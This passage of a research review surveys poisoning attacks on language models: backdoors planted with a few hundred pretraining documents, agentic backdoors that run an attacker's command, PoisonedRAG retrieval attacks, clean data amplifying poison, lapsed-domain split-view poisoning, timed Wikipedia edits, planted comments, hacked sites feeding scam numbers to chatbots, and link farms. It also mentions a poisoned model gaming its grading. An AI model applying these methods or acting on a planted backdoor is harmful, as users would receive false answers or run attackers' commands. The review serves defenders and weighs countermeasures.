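For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times.

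Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

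The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same number of documents worked about equally well on both. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

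### Why a number matters more than a percentage

Earlier research described poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be about 3.5 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, more than most attackers could place. If 250 documents were enough at that scale too, an attacker would need to control only one token in 14 million. This has not been established, because Olmo 3's dataset is more than 20 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

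Source filters that work with percentages can miss an attack that needs only a constant number of documents. For example, 250 poisoned pages on a large site would not reach China's 5% limit. Sampling the finished dataset doesn't help much either. If reviewers check 4,000 random documents out of a billion, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

Filters still force an attacker to plant more documents. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. At the 5.5% survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments, the attacker would need about 4,500 pages, before deduplication. But a developer can't count on a larger dataset to make the same 250 documents harmless. An allowlist therefore protects a model mainly by reducing the places where an attacker can write, and much less by adding good text.

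### Whether the poison survives later training

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining. It is also a simple behaviour that users would notice at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

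An older study had looked at this question with larger amounts of poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of them. They then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe conversations. They tried four attacks, and three had a measurable effect afterwards:

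| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat private instructions | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models above 1 billion parameters |
| Prefer a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

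The gibberish attack also persisted when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data. Every model had read the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poison mattered. Given Souly and colleagues' later results, the amount is the more useful figure. It was about one million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 that were enough in their study.

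Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They again poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then gave the models clean training in following instructions, safety and computer use. They ran each agent 32 times on every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, it was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

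Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because without the trigger the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, so a filter has little to detect.

The 0.1% in this experiment came to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. They trained only one model at that level, so the figure is uncertain. Still, the effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, which used a tenth as many documents. The number an attacker needs probably depends on how complicated the behaviour is, and 250 is not a general threshold.

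### Changing what a model tells everybody

Changing a model's belief about a subject affects every user who asks about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 comparisons of products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 comparisons of facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For the facts, they always planted the wrong answer. They used 40 wordings of each question in the poisoned data and tested with 10 others. After the later training, poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One 7-billion-parameter model generated a response saying that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

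This attack used far more material than the gibberish attack: about 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each comparison if the researchers divided it evenly. They tried smaller amounts only for gibberish, so less might also have worked here.

For a study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training dataset. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). In one test, the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The team was able to generate 150,000 such articles within 24 hours.

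The poisoned models looked normal on the most popular open medical benchmarks, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works. The researchers therefore checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the known relationships between them. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which can occur when a correct finding is too new to be in the graph. The graph is in effect a registry of facts, and it needs the same protection as a registry of sources.

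It is unclear whether the constant-number result applies to beliefs. A trigger phrase is rare, so almost no clean text contradicts the poisoned text about it, whereas a great deal of accurate text contradicts false claims about vaccines. The share of false documents on a subject may therefore matter more than their share of the whole dataset. If 1,000 accurate pages discuss the supplement and blood thinners, 250 false ones would make up a fifth of the text on the question, but if only ten accurate pages exist, the false ones would make up nearly all of it. Obscure treatments are probably the easiest targets, and raters are also less likely to have covered the sites that discuss them.

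### One to five pages for a retrieved answer

To change an answer through retrieval, an attacker needs the search to return a planted page and the page to sway the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attack doesn't involve training, so the size of the model's training data doesn't protect it.

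The standard experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou and colleagues. For each target question, they chose a wrong answer, had a language model write five texts supporting it, and adapted those texts to match the question. They then added the texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. In a test where the attacker had no access to the retrieval program's inner workings, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions. Five other attack methods each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

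Five planted texts among 2.7 million can be enough to change an answer because the model receives only the texts that the search returns. In the usual version of this experiment, the search returns five texts, so the planted ones can take every place. The genuine texts are then still in the database but have no influence on the answer.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) further reduced the number of planted texts, to one per question, and reports better results than existing attacks. The model usually sees that one text alongside genuine ones, so this is a harder test of whether it can change the answer.

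These databases are easier to attack than a well-run registry because the attacker can insert text directly and the search ranks it by similarity alone, regardless of who published it. Simple checks on the text are a weak substitute for knowing the source. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could catch planted text containing strange, computer-optimised strings, but not text that read naturally.

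In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reused the *PoisonedRAG* questions and planted texts with six small models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 4B. They measured how well they could detect the attack, not how often it succeeded. Their method looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved texts. At a balanced setting, it flagged more than 80% of the poisoned sets and about 13% of the clean ones. On 17 clean sets chosen because at least three texts supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. Five planted texts also agree with one another, which weakens agreement between sources as a reason to trust an answer.

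Shah and Ozgur's simulated web, described earlier, was closer to real search because the models could run further searches. Even so, a single false article at the top of the results still misled GPT-5 on many questions. Field audits of chatbots test live search more directly.

An attacker who relies on retrieval has to plant material for each question. Changing the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take 1,000 to 5,000 texts at the rates in these experiments, and all of them would have to stay online and keep ranking well. A backdoor in the training data needs no upkeep, but the attacker may have to wait months for a new model and cannot be sure that its training data will include the documents. A planted page can work as soon as a search engine indexes it. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hostile instructions hidden in retrieved content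 are in many cases a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for retrieval tools and agents already in use.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. In some cases, clean data can even create one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning small models on poisoned examples had little or no effect until they added clean examples of the same kind.

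In the main experiment, researchers told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers, trained a fresh copy of the model on them, and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

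Longer training does not explain the result, because the model still never answered in German when the researchers trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

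Clarke and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can link the German trait to either one, and linking it to the task takes a smaller change. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only thing that distinguishes the poisoned examples. They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

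L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q × n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the strength stays at 0.03 however much is added. The formula fits the general pattern, but it can't account for cases where a very large number of poisoned examples works without any clean data.

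The experiments consistently show that the kind of clean data matters. The German replies disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and became less common when they replaced only half. The attack also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones.

They found similar effects with other material. A model trained on 600 examples of outdated bird names showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to Michael, but in 71.9% after they added 20,000 examples of modern names to the training data. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading when instructed to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

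All this evidence comes from fine-tuning small models, mostly with one trigger name, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Clean data also weakened the poison in some earlier studies. But the results contradict the general rule that good data cancels the effect of bad data. They also undermine the practice of vetting a supplier by training a test model on its data alone and looking for bad behaviour. Such a test could miss a backdoor that appears only when the developer combines that data with similar material from trusted sources. Reading the data may not help either, since none of the number lists contained a word of German. Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

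Curators might accidentally supply the trigger themselves. If all pages from one site carry the same template, or a label with the site's address, that feature separates them from similar pages elsewhere, as the name Michael did in the experiment. A model could then learn a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the label. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this. Doing so would also remove the labels that helped models learn faster in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

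## How does false material enter through a source that is already trusted?

Registries usually approve a domain name, but the text on the site can change without anybody at the registry noticing. The domain may lapse and go to a new owner. A stranger may edit a wiki page just before somebody copies it, leave a comment under an article, or break into a site and upload a file. A site's approval is therefore weak evidence about what outsiders add to it and no evidence about its next owner.

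### Buying a lapsed domain

Some training datasets contain only a list of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions, and anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download the images from the original sites. Dataset publishers work this way because copies would be expensive to store and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described an attack on such lists that they call split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address:

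1. The curator finds a harmless picture at an address and adds the address and a caption to the list.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain, and the registration expires.
3. An attacker registers the domain and puts other pictures at the listed addresses.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but can't alter the captions or any copies already downloaded.

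To find out what this would cost, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022. They counted a domain as available if it had expired and a registrar was offering it for sale. They calculated that $1,000, spent first on the domains that hosted the most images per dollar, would buy between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. An updated table that includes three newer datasets gives lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would often have been enough for 0.01% of the images, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

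Older datasets were the most exposed. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

These shares are small, but some attacks require less. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the result. The model misidentified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. A similar attack, meant to get a chosen picture classified as unsafe for viewing, worked more than 90% of the time. Both tests concerned image recognition, so they don't show how much a language model's answers would change.

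The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these ten datasets. They bought six expired domains from each, responded to requests only with error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Searches of two datasets found no sign that anybody had carried out the attack. The CC3M search was for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Only one domain matched, and its new owner was a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every image. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that neither dataset had been attacked up to 2022, though an attacker who changed only a few images might have escaped notice.

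Text from Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because the archive stores the pages themselves, so a new owner can affect only later crawls. A registry of trusted sites has the same weakness as LAION's list. If staff review a medical site once a year and someone else buys its domain the day after a review, the site keeps its old score for almost a year. Carlini and colleagues used public registration records to see when someone had last bought a domain. A registry of 1,000 sites could run the same check every night and suspend any site with a new registration date until someone reviews it.

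### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site. It publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on those. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot.

Wikipedia's snapshots follow a public schedule and copy articles in a regular order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker can make a false edit shortly before then, and it will stay in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page. The researchers call this frontrunning. The attacker doesn't need to time an edit that editors never notice, such as a citation of a propaganda site.

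A well-timed edit can still fail if the article has already been copied or if an editor reverts the change before the article is copied. The researchers studied 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Allowing for both kinds of failure, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusive users, so nobody could realistically poison that many. The figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets through. The researchers made no edits themselves and based the estimate entirely on past records.

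Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and are more predictable. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### What the defences cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against split-view poisoning and two against frontrunning:

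| Attack | Defence | Main cost or limit | Adoption reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-view | Publish a hash of every image and reject downloads that don't match | Rejects harmless changes too | Six datasets added hashes |
| Frontrunning | Copy articles in random order over a longer period | Weaker if the attacker keeps restoring the edit | None; Wikipedia notified |
| Frontrunning | Hold the snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections | Later release, and somebody must choose the editors | None; Wikipedia notified |

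Hashes stop the split-view attack completely if the curator made them before the domain changed hands, but enforcing them discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, many of which had changed perhaps because a site resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture, would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures to fool it.

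The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made roughly three quarters of the requests they had logged. The option works only if users turn it on and the dataset supplies hashes. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared included no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the protection from a random order depends on how long editors take to find vandalism (Δ) and how long the snapshot takes (T):

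share of articles protected = 1 − Δ/T

If vandalism took an average of 2.5 hours to find and the snapshot were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be protected. Delaying the snapshot by a day would work roughly as well. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Neither measure helps much with an obscure article that nobody checks for weeks. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

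Common Crawl is harder to protect, since nobody reviews changes to ordinary web pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many sites. That would make an attack more difficult, but it would also exclude true claims that appear on only a few sites.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker who can write comments doesn't need to own a domain or know when anyone will copy it. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often such text would reach a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

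P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They measured the first on pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text and ran the copies through the Dolma 3 pipeline described earlier:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13%

That is a small share of the web but about twice the number of pages that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067% of the documents). Souly and colleagues' experiments produced a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.00134).

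Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 pages. But in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments had a form that anybody could use without an account. If the attacker is limited to such forms, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of random pages needed rises to about 820,000. Automated commenting could still reach that many, though spam filters and moderators would remove some of the comments.

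The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text. Graf and colleagues did not test whether so little text would create a backdoor.

To avoid possible harm to the owners and users of real websites, the researchers posted comments only to copies of WordPress, the most common commenting platform, on their own machines. They confirmed that the text survived extraction. Their calculation starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, but an attacker on the live web would lose some comments because the crawler never visited the page or visited it before the comment appeared. Commercial developers may use other crawlers and filters, so the 0.13% figure describes one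 open pipeline and could be too high or too low for another.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise false comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the revisions did not significantly increase the share that passed. Genuine comments passed only slightly more often than planted ones, at 7.2% against 5.5%. The filters evaluate the whole page, and a short comment rarely changes the result.

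Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and a trigger for unsafe replies in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against false claims in ordinary language, because a careful rewriter is supposed to preserve what a text claims.

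### What planted comments did to small models

To measure the effect on a model, Graf and colleagues wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into pretraining data for models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned the models on clean examples of conversation and safety. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two brands were swapped, and recorded how often each model gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the promoted brand.

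Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens:

| Parameters | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
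| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the smaller dose, 0.001% of training tokens, worked better on larger models, probably because they were trained on more poisoned tokens in total. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so this dose was about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the earlier finding that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the training data.

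Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. Each of the three comparisons had only 20 test pairs, so the two or three points left in the largest model could be partly chance. The exchanges in these tests carried labels for the user and the assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the 0.1% dose still added 18.2 points to the largest model before tuning. After tuning, that model favoured the promoted brands slightly less than a clean one did.

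Large models may not be immune. Zhang and colleagues, whose brand comparisons the study reused, found a consistent shift after later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used a different training recipe, and neither study explains why the results differ.

An attacker would also find it hard to reach these doses with comments. HalfLife's 0.13% is a share of pages, and a comment is only a small part of a page. If the average page has 1,000 tokens and the comment 50, an attacker who commented on every page with a comment section would supply only about 0.007% of the text. So comments are a plausible way to get false text into pretraining data, but this study gives little evidence that they would change what a finished chatbot recommends.

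### Why advertisements don't work

Advertising networks also let strangers pay to place text on respected pages. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

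They then opened 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the code. Three quarters of the slots now held advertisements in separate frames, whose contents a browser hides from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, but this was Google's own topic suggestions and stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles. A site's owner approves these and publishes them as ordinary pages, so the technical obstacle would not keep them out of a training set.

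### How developers could treat comments differently

The simplest defence Graf and colleagues suggest is for extraction programs to recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the article. Dropping all comments would lose useful discussion of the kind Olmo 3's developers deliberately took from Reddit. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account, though this would penalise many honest blogs. Another suggestion is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag recently added comments. This would catch a sudden campaign but also flag every lively discussion.

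Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web without any work by AI developers. Graf and colleagues warn that models for less widely used languages may be at greater risk, because a campaign of the same size would make up a larger share of the available text.

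### Hacked pages that reached AI answers

Real campaigns have planted false material in sources that AI systems retrieve from, and most were run by scammers who want people to ring a false customer-service number. In July 2025, ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* described PDF files with such numbers on university and government sites. The security company found dozens that had appeared within 24 hours on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. It also named the sites of the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board and the Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis. A medical registry might well list the latter. The scammers then spread links to the files on public forums, and AI systems gave out the numbers as genuine.

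ZeroFox attributes this to Gemini and Copilot's trust in .gov and .edu addresses, but it doesn't show how either system scores its sources. The scammers had written the pages as questions and answers, so the pages may instead have been retrieved because they matched the question well.

Other companies have found the same method. Graphika, which studies online manipulation, traced a campaign to PDF files on 14 websites that had probably been hacked, including local government and university pages. A search engine's AI summary had listed one of the false phone numbers as a contact for Apple Pay. Graphika had been tracking that number in similar scams since at least November 2016, long before the AI summary repeated it.

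In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that an AI assistant had given a scam call centre's number when asked for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave the same number for booking a British Airways flight. Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, although ZeroFox had described much the same thing five months earlier. In some tests the assistant gave the airline's correct number but still retrieved pages containing false ones, so checking only the final answers would miss part of the problem.

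All three companies sell protection against these threats, and none of them measured how often an ordinary user would get a false number. But their accounts agree on the method and give specific examples. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were still sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. Those numbers did not necessarily come from hacked sites.

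An allowlist of respected institutions would not reliably keep out false material. Over 14 months, Snopes (2024) observed scammers gaining access to websites associated with the WHO, the state of Texas, Harvard and other universities to promote gummies. The scammers wanted to appear in search results rather than chatbot answers, but OpenAI's own medical example allows the WHO's site. In the supplement example, the hospital's leaflet scores 0.72. If an attacker uploaded a false PDF with a relevance of 0.95 to the hospital's site, the PDF would get the site's score of 0.9 because of the hospital's good reputation. Its total score would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it would rank first.

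### Sites under new owners

In 2025, James Brockbank of the search-marketing firm Digitaloft asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and looked at its sources. Some were pages on sites that seemed to have been hacked, including those of a domestic-violence lawyer in California and an American summer camp. The casino text on the camp's page was white on a white background, so a human reviewer would not have seen it.

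Other sources were lapsed domains with new owners. One had belonged to NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018, and another to a charity for people with drug and alcohol problems. The NVA domain was now promoting casinos outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people with gambling problems bar themselves from betting sites. It still had links from about 9,100 other domains, including those of the BBC and CNN. Those links were meant for the charity, but a score calculated from links would credit them to the casino promoter.

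Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* notes that these were personal tests, not a comprehensive study. Brockbank suspects that ChatGPT favoured the pages because their domains had authority and their dates were recent, but he did not test either explanation. The examples do show that ChatGPT did not filter out these domains at the time, even though their ownership had changed.

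Many such domains are available. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, Knibbs found for the magazine WIRED that one businessman in Serbia ran more than 2,000 revived sites, including the former sites of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and of an official Vatican body. Chávez and Haas (2025) reported in *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* that somebody filled the website of the Ashland Daily Tidings, a local Oregon newspaper that closed in 2023, with AI-generated articles.

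A domain can remain valuable even if its owner had a bad reputation, because formulas such as PageRank count a link from a newspaper the same way whether the article praised or criticized the owner. Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm, closed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* that the firm's old domain now hosts AI-written articles with extensive plagiarism and at least one invented author.

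A check of registration dates would have caught a lapsed domain like NVA's, but it can miss the sale of a working publication. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought news sites such as VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily and filled them with AI-written articles under fake authors' names. The sites' stories often appeared at the very top of Google News. The company stopped publishing, at least for a time, after the journalists exposed it in September 2026. These cases concern search traffic, but Brockbank's examples suggest that a chatbot could cite such sites too.

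A registry can deal with part of this by approving only the section of a site that its staff reviewed, and by suspending the site's score after a change of owner until they review it again. To detect a sale like those of Brown Brothers Media, the staff would also have to watch the site itself for signs such as a new publisher's name, unfamiliar authors or a sudden jump in the number of articles.

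## How do fabricated sources get onto a list or up a ranking?

An attacker who can't take over a trusted site can invent new sources, and inventing a hundred is often not much harder than inventing one. Fabricated sources get onto lists because curators and ranking formulas rely on links, visits, citations and the names on an editorial board, all of which are easy to fake. The best records of these fakes come from scholarly publishing, where researchers have tracked them for years.

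### Why one party can pass as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined a network of computers that know one another only through the messages they exchange. Most of his assumptions favour the defender. Every message arrives, and cryptography stops anyone from impersonating an existing participant. But participants can create as many new identities as they like, and no central authority confirms that each belongs to a different party. He proved that one party can then always pass as several, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about resources and coordination.

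Without an authority, the only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are different is to do something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for one. Douceur derived four limits on such tests. For a registry of medical websites with no central staff, they would mean the following:

- A company with 50 times the resources of the smallest clinic that the test must let in can pass as 50 clinics.
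- If applicants take the test at different times, the company can reuse the same resources each time and pass as any number of clinics.
- If three listed sites can vouch for a new one, an attacker who controls three listed sites can add as many as it likes.
- If the honest sites don't coordinate when they test applicants, even an attacker with the resources of one small clinic can add many. With 900 honest sites and three vouchers per applicant, it can add 300, by satisfying a different group of three each time.

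A registry run by a foundation has the central authority that Douceur's model lacks, so it can in principle prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them, but adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. The foundation's staff have to find out for themselves who is behind each site, and domain names are little help because one person can register a dozen.

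The same problem defeats rules that accept a claim if enough sites agree. If five independent sites each had a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance of all five making it would be 1 in 100,000. If one company writes all five sites, the chance is 10%, and if the company is lying, all five will repeat the lie.

### Link farms

Let b be the baseline score that PageRank gives every page. Suppose an attacker creates k pages with no incoming links, and each links only to the supplement portal. Each fake page scores b and passes on 85% of it. If nobody else links to the portal, its score is

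PR(portal) = b + k × 0.85 × b = (1 + 0.85k) × b

With 100 fake pages, the portal gets 86 times the baseline, or about 13 times the score of an average page. If the portal also links back to all 100 pages and nothing else, the score circulates between them and the portal's score rises to about 310 times the baseline.

TrustRank gives unvetted pages no baseline score, so the 100 fake pages have no trust to pass on until a trusted page links to the portal. If this link brings the portal an amount of trust x, and the portal links only to fake pages that link back, its score rises to about 3.6x, whether there is one fake page or 100. The attacker doesn't need a large farm, but does need a link from a trusted page, which might come from a lapsed domain or a comment section.

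The formula from Burdisso and colleagues described earlier resists farms of new sites for the same reason. But another formula they tested rates a site by the sites it links to, and the site's owner chooses those links. Under that formula, a fake clinic could improve its score by linking to reputable sources.

### How cheaply popularity can be faked

Some security tools use lists of popular websites as allowlists, on the assumption that popular sites are probably safe. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *Tranco*, tried to get their own test domains onto four such lists:

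| List | What it counts | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Visits by users of its browser extension | Forged a single page visit | Top million |
| Alexa | Visits to sites that subscribe to its tracking service, from $19.99 a month | Forged up to 16,000 visits a day | Rank 28,798 |
| Cisco Umbrella | Internet addresses that look up a domain | Looked it up from about 1,000 addresses | About rank 200,000 |
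| Majestic | Networks with pages that link to a site | Bought links and a subscription for $500 | Top million |
| Quantcast | Visitors in the United States | Forged visits for over a month | Not ranked |

The prices are out of date, but the weakness is general. Each list measures a small sample of internet activity, so a few forged signals can look significant. Alexa ranked a domain that did not exist. Le Pochat and colleagues reported their findings to all four companies, and none removed the test domains from its rankings.

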